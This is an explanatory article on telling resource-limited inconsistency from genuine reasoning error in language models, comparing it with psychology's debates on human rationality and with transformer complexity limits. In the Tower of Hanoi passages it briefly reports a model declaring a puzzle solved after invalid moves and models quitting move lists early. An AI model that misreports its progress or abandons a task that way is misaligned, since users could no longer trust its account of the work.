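# Telling resource-limited incoherence from genuine reasoning error in language models

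## What is an incoherent answer, and what resources does a language model reason with?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by producing text. Their answers are often inconsistent. A model may call a statement true in one conversation and false in the next, change its answer because the question was reworded, or fail at a problem that looks easier than ones it has just solved. Some of these failures go away when the model can use more computation, which suggests that it had too little. Others remain or get worse, and may come from how the model approaches the problem.

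Long multiplication shows what a shortage of computation looks like. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) prints the output of a very small model multiplying 983 by 43. The model split the problem into six smaller products and got all six right. The format then required it to add them in one go, with no space for running totals, and it answered 43,992. The correct sum is 42,269. Larger models of the same type did no better at answering outright: according to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models of two to twelve layers all got fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right. The study behind that report, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), also trained a model on examples with written working, which the researchers removed bit by bit, and that model reached perfect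 accuracy. (The best current models have left this particular difficulty behind. In an informal test by sanand0, in *LLM Mental Math*, updated in June 2026, three of them got every product right, up to nine digits by nine.)

The two multiplication models had different training, so comparing them can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of training. A counting experiment in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) separates these effects better, because most of its models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing anything else. With the switch off, median accuracy at counting items in a short passage fell from 100% for three items to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. With it on, accuracy stayed high over a wider range of item counts.

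Other errors remain even when the model reasons in full. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked two Qwen models each question twice, first for an immediate answer and then with room to reason. When the immediate answer was wrong, full reasoning led to the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The 62% comes from questions about short narratives with only a few options each, where a model can easily pick the same wrong option twice by chance. Chance explains much less of the 26%, which comes from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options.

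*TuringSpace* (2026) traces such errors in visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. In 68% of the failed attempts, the misreading that caused the failure appeared within the first two steps. In their later reasoning, models questioned that misreading at least once in 89.4% of attempts and abandoned it in 7.5%. Longer reasoning also contained more invented evidence for the mistake, though harder puzzles may lead to both.

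### Four kinds of incoherence

A model's answers are incoherent when they cannot all be right, or when they differ even though nothing relevant has changed. Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature in *Consistency in Language Models* and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Most experiments look for one of four kinds of incoherence.

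The plainest kind of incoherence is contradiction between answers. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 as the options. Asked which options were correct, GPT-4 picked 9, the right answer. Asked which were incorrect, it picked 9, 10 and 11. It had therefore called 9 both correct and incorrect, and its second reply implied that 7 and 8 were correct. Ahn and Yin score inconsistency by comparing the options picked in the first reply with those not rejected in the second. A score of 0 means the two sets match, and 100 means they share nothing, as in this example. GPT-4 averaged about 40 over three mathematical tests, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B about 80. Both models are now old, and their scores matter less than the form of the test.

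Violations of a rule of logic or probability are a little harder to detect, since each answer can look sensible alone. Novikova and colleagues list several logical rules that researchers use. Under negation, a statement and its denial must get opposite verdicts. Under transitivity, a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z must accept that X implies Z. A model breaks a rule of probability if it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and the chance of rain with wind at 40%, because two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

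Disagreement between samples means that a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice in the same words. This counts as incoherence only if the question has one right answer, so a model that writes two different poems for the same prompt is not being incoherent.

A model is also incoherent when it gives conflicting answers to differently worded questions that mean the same thing. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many cases in which rewording a question without changing its meaning, or reordering its information, changed the result.

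A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. In Ahn and Yin's experiments, Llama-3 and Falcon seldom changed their answers between samples or rewordings but contradicted themselves heavily when the question was reversed. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports the same unevenness across different tests. A single "consistency score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which check produced it.

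Incoherence also differs from inaccuracy. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. A model can also be coherently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines the extreme case, a self-consistent error, as one where fifteen random samples and the answer the model gives with randomness switched off all mean the same thing and are all wrong. Comparing samples cannot catch such an error. Making answers coherent does not necessarily make them accurate either. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents methods for making a model's answers agree with each other, but reports finding no effective way to make them agree with reality at the same time.

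### How a model produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text. This whole process is called a pass, and it produces one token. The program running the model adds that token to the text and starts another pass, repeating until the answer is complete.

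What the layers calculate depends on the model's parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that training sets and that ordinary use leaves alone.

The number of layers is the same for every token, so each pass contains the same number of successive steps however hard the question is. Mathematicians have proved limits on what a single pass can compute. A model can get around the fixed number of steps by writing down intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input to every later pass. If the small model that failed on 983 × 43 had been able to write that 36,000 and 2,700 make 38,700, it could have started the next addition from there. The tokens that a model generates as working before its answer are called reasoning tokens. Many recent models produce thousands of them, and some let the user choose a level of effort.

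The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring candidates. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 100%. Novikova and colleagues warn that high settings can make a model look more erratic than it is, because they lead it to produce tokens it normally wouldn't.

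Random sampling also makes voting possible. In self-consistency voting, the program samples several answers to one question and returns the most common. (The name is unfortunate, since "self-consistency" also serves in the literature as a general word for coherence.) The hope is that wrong answers scatter while right ones coincide. Shen and Yao put the condition for success in one line:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

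Here p is the share of samples that are right, and κ is the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. Drawing more samples doesn't change either one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half its wrong answers agree, Δ is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.1, and with enough samples the vote settles on the right answer even though most samples are wrong. If 90% of its wrong answers agree, Δ is −0.14, and drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

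### The resources that experimenters vary

The resources that matter here are the number of parameters, reasoning tokens, samples and subproblems, and the context length. Changing the number of parameters means training another model, with different weights and perhaps different tendencies. An experimenter can change the other four without changing the weights. The computation these four use is called test-time compute because it happens while the model is answering, not during training.

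In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per question. Each model's weights, temperature and token limit stayed the same, so any difference between the two conditions has to come from the reasoning. Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but in all ten comparisons it also made the remaining wrong answers coincide more, and voting across samples can't correct errors that coincide. This is evidence against treating reasoning and repeated sampling as interchangeable resources.

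Splitting a task into subproblems differs from asking for longer reasoning because someone other than the model may do the splitting. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into four subproblems: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. The model was then trained on each subproblem, which changed its weights. Subproblems can also be used without changing the weights if the program around the model, called the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), passes them to the model one at a time.

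Context length is the amount of text a model has to work from, which includes the question, any documents, and its own working so far. It is an unusual resource because a model benefits from having room for more text but can become less accurate as that room fills. In the counting experiment, accuracy fell when a long passage contained many items, even with reasoning switched on.

### Two verdicts, and what lies between them

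An inconsistency is a resource-limited error if the same model, with the same weights, would have avoided it given more steps, tokens or samples. It is a genuine reasoning error if it comes from a faulty rule or representation, and more computation with that rule or representation would not correct it. If a bigger model gets the question right, that does not by itself show that the smaller one was only short of resources.

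This division differs from the more usual ones. Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types: fundamental failures that stem from a model's design, limitations in particular domains, and a lack of robustness to small changes in the question. More computation might or might not fix an error of any of these types.

A single wrong answer rarely shows what caused it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the model Qwen3-8B writing out 62 × 79 by the school method. Both partial products, 558 and 4,340, are right, but the model adds them to 4,858 instead of 4,898, and the wrong digit does not involve a carry. This could be a performance error, a passing lapse that a second attempt would not repeat. It could also be a computational limitation, a stable limit on processing that keeps a sound method from producing the right result, or the model could have a bad rule for adding.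 We would need further trials to know which. A failure can also come from an auxiliary factor, a cause outside the ability being tested, such as a token limit that stops the model before it can state its answer.

Even with many trials, some errors are hard to classify as either resource-limited incoherence or genuine reasoning error. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a slightly edited version of the correct program that would reproduce the answer exactly. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles at low reasoning effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high. At every level, edited programs reproduced more than half of the errors they analysed, so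 the model often seems to have applied a wrong rule correctly. Yet the number of these errors fell from 1,565 at low effort to 355 at high effort, with the same weights. A matching program does not prove that the model followed that program, but the result suggests that a model can apply a faulty rule because it stopped looking too early, and that more computation can lead it to a different rule. This is why the definition of a genuine reasoning error includes the words "with that rule".

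A model can also fail to use knowledge it has. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It answered "walk" every time, which is wrong because the car has to be there. More samples would hardly have helped, but when the prompt told the model to set out the situation and the task before deciding, it was right 85% of the time. That prompt supplied both direction and extra tokens, and the study is too small to separate their effects. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions with similar traps. The best of twelve models avoided 54.8% of them, but this figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers selected questions that models tend to fail. Better evidence of unused knowledge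 is that models could often supply the missing fact when the researchers asked for it without the distracting task.

Some errors look like faulty rules only because nobody has yet varied the model's resources. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from well-known riddles. In one altered riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday, and the question is how that is possible. The answer is ordinary counting, but models often gave the solution to the original riddle, in which Friday is the horse. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people did better on the altered ones. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the experiment leaves open whether more reasoning would have corrected the errors.

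Whether more reasoning would fix an error also depends on the model and the kind of problem. *CaveBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini on the same 200 questions about physical apparatus, at low and high reasoning effort. With higher effort, Sol's overall score rose from 59.5% to 74%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8%. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about a device that shows stress in transparent material.

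## How do psychologists tell limited capacity from irrationality in people?

Psychologists faced this problem with people decades before anyone studied it in language models. One of their best-known puzzles is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a card that pairs an A with some other number can break the rule. Most people pick A and 3, or A alone. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) reports that only five of a group of 128 university students solved a version of the puzzle.

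Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Reason and Rationality* describes a pessimistic reading, on which ordinary people lack the rules needed for many reasoning tasks and fall back on simple shortcuts that mislead them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen rejected this reading in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), arguing that people's underlying methods of reasoning are correct and that their mistakes come from accidental interference with them.

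Some philosophers went further and argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. Stich attributes to Daniel Dennett the argument that we can only make sense of something as having beliefs if it is rational, so a creature that inferred irrationally would not be inferring at all. Stich replies that we often describe people as having inconsistent beliefs, and do so easily when we can imagine making the same mistake. Some people who fail the selection task see the hidden side of a card, agree that it breaks the rule, and still insist that they did not need to look at it. We can coherently say that they believe this. If Stich is right, argument alone cannot rule out irrationality, and we have to examine the errors people make.

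### Four excuses for a wrong answer

Many of the disputed errors are departures from a norm, the answer that logic, probability theory or decision theory requires. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, discuss four explanations of such errors that are consistent with human rationality.

A person who overlooks the 7 may have stopped paying attention for a moment, which would be a performance error. The task may need more memory or processing than the person has, which would be a computational limitation. The psychologist may have marked the answers against the wrong norm. Or the person may have understood the task differently and given a good answer to another question. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested this for the selection task, because someone who takes it as a request to gather evidence about a general rule has good reason to turn over A and 3. Errors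 that none of these four explanations can account for are systematic irrationality.

Philosophers have taken the appeal to limited capacity seriously. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains, Christopher Cherniak used the phrase "finitary predicament" for the fact that every agent has a body and a location, and therefore limited information. Stich, who opposed the view that people must be rational, accepted limited capacity as an excuse in a later book. He thought it perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that "requires a brain the size of a blimp".

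With four excuses available, though, a defender of human rationality can explain away nearly any error. Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments with Amos Tversky had produced many of the disputed errors, complained in 1981 that the excuses were like a defence lawyer's pleas of "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes", one of which was sure to work. Stanovich and West answered that each excuse implies a pattern in which people make which errors, and that researchers can check for that pattern.

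### Testing the excuses

Stanovich and West first tested whether people's mistakes are performance errors, or passing lapses. If every mistake is a lapse, people who fail one task should be no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. The correlation between two tasks is 0 when their scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. In two studies, students did tasks that included the selection task, judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe, and weighing statistics against a friend's vivid story. Scores on different tasks correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, and by more after correction for measurement noise. So lapses can't explain all the errors, though they surely explain some. Being tired for the whole session could also make a student do badly on every task, but it would not explain why scores were related to an exam taken on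 another day.

Stanovich and West measured cognitive capacity with the SAT, an exam American universities use for admissions. If an error comes from a computational limitation, people with more capacity should make it less often. Correct answers on the selection task correlated with SAT scores at 0.39. A combined score over seven other measures and tasks, some repeated from the first study, correlated at 0.55, so SAT scores accounted for about 30% of its variation.

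Limited capacity seems to explain only some of the errors people make on the selection task. On a version about travel destinations, 17 of 214 students were right, and their average SAT score was 83 points above that of the others. Yet among students in the top quarter of the sample for ability, 82% failed a selection task of this kind, and on every task in the two studies, some students of below-average ability got the right answer. Capacity helps, but it does not strictly determine who can solve the task. Familiar content made more difference than capacity. With the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 students chose correctly, and the SAT gap shrank to 36 points. This does not prove that they already had the logical rule, because everyday knowledge about checking ages leads to the same cards.

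When an error doesn't correlate with cognitive capacity, there is little support for explaining it by limited capacity. For example, how much students overestimated their own knowledge was almost unrelated to their SAT scores. This doesn't by itself show that anyone was irrational, because the norm used to judge the answers or the interpretation of the task could still be wrong.

To test whether a norm gives the right answer, Stanovich and West borrowed Paul Slovic and Tversky's idea that the better people understand a problem, the more they should favour the right answer. If the norm is right, abler students should therefore be more likely to give the answer it requires. They were on most tasks, but not on a problem about medical testing. In that problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students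 had to estimate the chance that someone picked at random who tests positive has the disease. Out of 1,000 people, about one ill person and 50 healthy people will test positive, so the chance is just under 2%. The students who answered above 90% had higher ability than those who answered below 10%.

Stanovich and West saw this as a possible sign that the standard norm does not fit the problem, and some philosophers do dispute whether the general rate of a disease is relevant to one person's case. But when Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate" from the question, the pattern partly reversed, which suggests that many able students had misunderstood the phrase. The views of able people are some evidence about which norm is right, but confusing wording can mislead them too.

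Rewording a question is a more direct way to find out whether people have misread it. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. In the original experiment, 85% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which it cannot be, for the reason given earlier about rain and wind. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the share who made the error fell to 57%. Misreading seems to explain a good part of the error, but more than half of the people still made it. Howard Margolis also argued that misreading does not always excuse the error, because some readings are so far from the words of the question that adopting one is itself a serious mistake.

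When Stanovich and West removed the part of each score that SAT results could predict, the remaining parts still correlated across tasks. They were also related to questionnaire answers about thinking style, such as willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. Stanovich and West concluded that some of the gap between people's answers and the norms reflects systematic irrationality. That may be right, but the SAT is an imperfect measure of capacity, so removing its influence does not remove all of capacity's influence.

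A deeper weakness of the method is that it compares people who have more capacity with people who have less. Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden objected in 1991 that nobody had shown that people would follow the norms if their own capacity increased. Stanovich and West answered that abler people are, in effect, people with increased capacity. But abler people also differ in schooling, habits and interests, any of which could explain their better answers.

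### When more effort stops helping

A person's effort is easier to change than their capacity, and Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow used this difference in 1975 to separate two kinds of limit on performance. They imagined a curve showing how performance on a task changes as someone puts more resources into it, such as processing effort and memory. Smith (2003), in *Resource Allocation Theory*, describes the idealised curve. Below some minimum of resources, nothing happens. At that minimum, performance jumps to a basic level, and then it improves as resources increase, though it may level off until another minimum is reached. All of this is the resource-limited region. Once the person has done all the processing that can be done, the curve stays flat however much effort they add. This is the data-limited region, where better performance would need better data.

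"Data" has to be read broadly here. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, wrote the relationship as

P = f(STP, R)

where P is performance, R is the resources that a person puts in, and STP stands for "subject-task parameters", the conditions that effort cannot change at that moment. Their example is counting the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The counter can concentrate harder, but has to make do with the light there is and with whatever skill they have at telling a rooster from a hen. If concentrating harder no longer helps, the light may be too dim, or the counter may not know what a hen looks like.

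A flat curve shows that extra effort has stopped helping, but not whether the fault lies in the input or in the person. A short flat stretch isn't enough to show that effort has stopped helping, since the curve might rise again further on.

Navon and Gopher also doubted that there is a single resource to measure. They compared the mind to a farm, which needs land, labour, water and fertiliser. Adding water does little for a farmer who is short of land. Similarly, a task might need more of one mental capacity and gain nothing from more of another.

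This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If two tasks interfere with each other when someone does them together, a theorist can say that they compete for the same resource. If they don't interfere, the theorist can say that they use different resources. Without an independent way to identify the resources, both outcomes fit the theory. Navon himself became one of the main critics. In *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984), he argued that many effects which psychologists attribute to limited resources would be just as likely without them, and that even the tests they considered most diagnostic had serious constraints. (In the folk tale behind the title, a traveller makes soup from a stone and everything else that goes into the pot.) Navon could tolerate some circularity in a theory that predicted a wide range of results, but he wrote that without such predictions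 the notion of resources might be "excess baggage".

Rensink and Provan (1991), in *The Analysis of Resource-limited Vision Systems*, agreed that the early work had not produced the insights people had hoped for. They recommended starting from limits that a researcher can define without knowing how the brain is built, such as the time and memory a computation needs. Psychologists still argue about the older kind of resource theory. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) proposes explaining attention as selection, without assuming a limited capacity.

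### The best procedure a limited mind can run

A more recent approach makes the cost of thinking part of the definition of good reasoning. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman set it out in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2015), and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, developed it further. For a single judgement or decision, and with some of their notation removed, the central formula is

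h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h] }

Here H is the set of procedures that a particular brain can run, and h is one of them. The first term is the expected utility of the procedure's result. The second is the utility the person can expect to lose by using time and mental resources on the procedure instead of on something else. "Argmax" picks the procedure for which the difference between the two terms is greatest, and h* is that procedure.

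Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, and 0.3 points are deducted for each second spent. A careful method that is right 95% of the time and takes ten seconds earns 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points on average. A quick method that is right 80% of the time and takes one second earns 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. The quick method is then the rational choice, although it gives four times as many wrong answers. If the deduction is only 0.1 points per second, the careful method is the better choice, averaging 8.5 points to the quick method's 7.9.

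Errors from the quick method are as hard to classify as the wrong rules in the coloured-grid puzzles, because the person might switch to a better method if they had plenty of time.

Lieder and Griffiths assume that evolution, learning and mental development have usually found a good procedure already, so people do not need to solve the formula in their heads. To identify that procedure, a researcher describes the problem, proposes a set of procedures and the time and mental effort each one takes, finds the best one, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

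That last step is risky because a researcher who can freely adjust the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Researchers can guard against this by basing those assumptions on separate evidence and accepting the result when people's behaviour isn't optimal. For example, in experiments where people earn points for correctly judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, theorists have worked out how much evidence a person should collect before answering to earn points fastest. People collected more than that, contrary to the usual complaint that they decide too quickly. Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the formula as a method for building models of thought, not as a new standard for judging it.

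### What carries over to language models

The four excuses apply to language models as well as to people, and each must still make a testable prediction. Two of the tests are much easier to run on a model. Stanovich and West had to infer from correlations whether an error was a passing lapse, because a person who gets the same puzzle again may remember it. An experimenter can give a model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the error recurs. Lopes and Oden's objection is also much weaker for models, since the experimenter can give one model more reasoning tokens without changing its weights. The experimenter can then plot Norman and Bobrow's curve by measuring accuracy at different numbers of tokens.

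Psychologists' checks for a wrong norm or a misread question apply to language models almost unchanged. They are still necessary because a model that answers a question other than the one intended will probably do so on every attempt, and the error will look like a stable defect in reasoning.

Correlations between individuals were informative in Stanovich and West's studies because the students were separate people with separate histories. Language models often share training text, and some learn from the output of others, so two models may make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to capacity. Lopes and Oden's objection also applies to comparing a large model with a small one, because they are two different models.

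When applied to people, resource-rational analysis relies on the idea that evolution and experience have penalized wasted thought. Whether anything similar has shaped a language model depends on its training, which may have penalized reasoning tokens or let the model use them freely. A model's habit of answering too soon is therefore not necessarily a sensible way to save computation.

On Norman and Bobrow's idealised curve, extra resources may fail to improve performance, but they never reduce it. Gemini's score on the questions about physical apparatus, however, fell by almost half when the model reasoned with more effort. To describe such a result, an experimenter needs a third region of the curve, where the additional reasoning itself causes errors.

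## Is the model reasoning badly, or running out of steps?

Steps have the most exactly defined limits of all the resources a language model uses. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, theorists can prove that certain failures come from a shortage of steps. The cause is harder to identify when a real model fails a real task. In 2025, researchers argued publicly over whether failures on a set of puzzles showed bad reasoning, too few steps or faulty tests.

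### What a single pass cannot do

Five cups stand in a row: A, B, C, D, E. Swapping the first two gives B, A, C, D, E, and then swapping the second and third gives B, C, A, D, E. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B, D, E. Because the order matters, you can't find the final arrangement just by counting how often each swap occurs.

A person would follow the cups one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately can take only as many steps in sequence as its layers allow. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps need three rounds of this, and 1,000 swaps need ten. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails on a long enough list.

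To ask whether some cleverer method would succeed, theorists compare two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is, as long as the circuit doesn't grow too wide. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the pairwise method does. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers stay inside TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five items through any sequence of rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, since, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, every other state-tracking task in that family can be converted into it. If a single pass could track the cups through lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. The standard view is that they differ, but this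 is a conjecture. (With four cups or fewer, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) implies that a shortcut with a fixed number of layers exists.)

The limit comes from processing all the tokens of a text in parallel, which is also what makes transformers practical to train. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any other architecture built to train at the same scale will probably have similar limits.

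Experiments partly support the theory. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), transformers trained to track rearrangements of five items needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy on longer sequences. However, the same happened on a related task for which a fixed number of layers should be enough in theory. Training may not find the weights that would let a network solve a task, even when such weights exist. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers trained on this kind of task learn largely separate solutions for each length. Such a model may fail on a longer sequence because it never learned a general rule, even if it has enough layers.

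### What written steps add

If the model writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, it has to apply only one swap per pass. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with one or two layers can track any such sequence this way.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering, relative to the length n of its input. If that number grows only with the logarithm of n (roughly ten tokens for an input of 1,000), the model gains very little, and they found no concrete reasoning problem on which it would help. If the number grows in proportion to n, the model can do anything a finite automaton can. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as the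 120 possible arrangements of five cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers with no limit on written steps can simulate any computer program.

Like the single-pass result, these results assume that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of what transformers can do also assume an idealised form of attention, the operation that draws information from earlier tokens, and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. The proofs of what transformers cannot do hold without those alterations, but they again imply real limits on particular problems only if unproven conjectures are true. Most importantly, the positive results show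 that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them.

So if a model loses track of the cups in one pass but gets them right when it can write, its error was resource-limited. If it still fails when it writes one line per swap, the theory can't attribute the failure to a lack of steps. But the model could have slipped while writing one of the lines, rather than reasoned badly.

### How small slips add up

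The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. Its chance of making L moves without an error is 0.999ᴸ.

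| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

The model's rule and reliability are the same in every row, even though a graph of the results would make it look able to reason through small puzzles but not large ones. Reducing the slips to one in 10,000 would raise its success with thirteen disks from almost zero to 44%.

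A steep fall in accuracy on larger puzzles doesn't show whether a model is using a real algorithm or matching patterns. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped steeply, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. They hypothesized that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on pattern matching should collapse. But the formula they give for compounding errors predicts a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model using a sound algorithm. Their finding that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is better evidence of narrow, puzzle-specific methods.

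The formula assumes that slips are independent and that the model never catches one. Real runs can break both assumptions. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, working on seven disks. Its moves were correct up to move 22, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. From then on it was reasoning about a position that no longer existed. It made 40 more invalid moves and reported at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

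### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which made this problem famous. The study used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a line have to change sides; Blocks World, in which the solver restacks lettered blocks; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

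The main comparison was between models with and without extended reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, all of which are now old. On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Extended reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

Two other findings attracted the most attention. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. And when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, their accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. Shojaee and colleagues expected that following an algorithm would take much less computation than devising one, so they took this as a sign that the models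 were bad even at carrying out logical steps.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. It argued that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning ability. Some models had deliberately stopped listing moves, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and models scored zero on them. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, even though the checker accepted both. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, and nearly all the answers were right, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

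The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs. The objection about output length is much weaker. Lawsen's first draft overestimated how many tokens the models needed. The corrected figure of ten tokens per move leaves room for about twelve disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen then suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This may explain some unfinished lists of moves, but not the illegal moves. In their response to critics, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten disks the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100, long before the models could run out of space.

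The program for fifteen disks doesn't settle the matter, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce the program from memory. The program does show that the models had a correct rule in some form. They could not apply it hundreds of times in a row, but compounding slips could explain that failure.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by running R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always chose its top-scoring token. It still collapsed, slightly earlier than with random sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors could still compound, because the top-scoring move can be wrong in a small share of positions and a longer puzzle contains more of them.

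Their own figures fit compounding errors fairly well here. With sampling, R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which implies a success rate of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time. R1's measured success rate at nine disks was zero.

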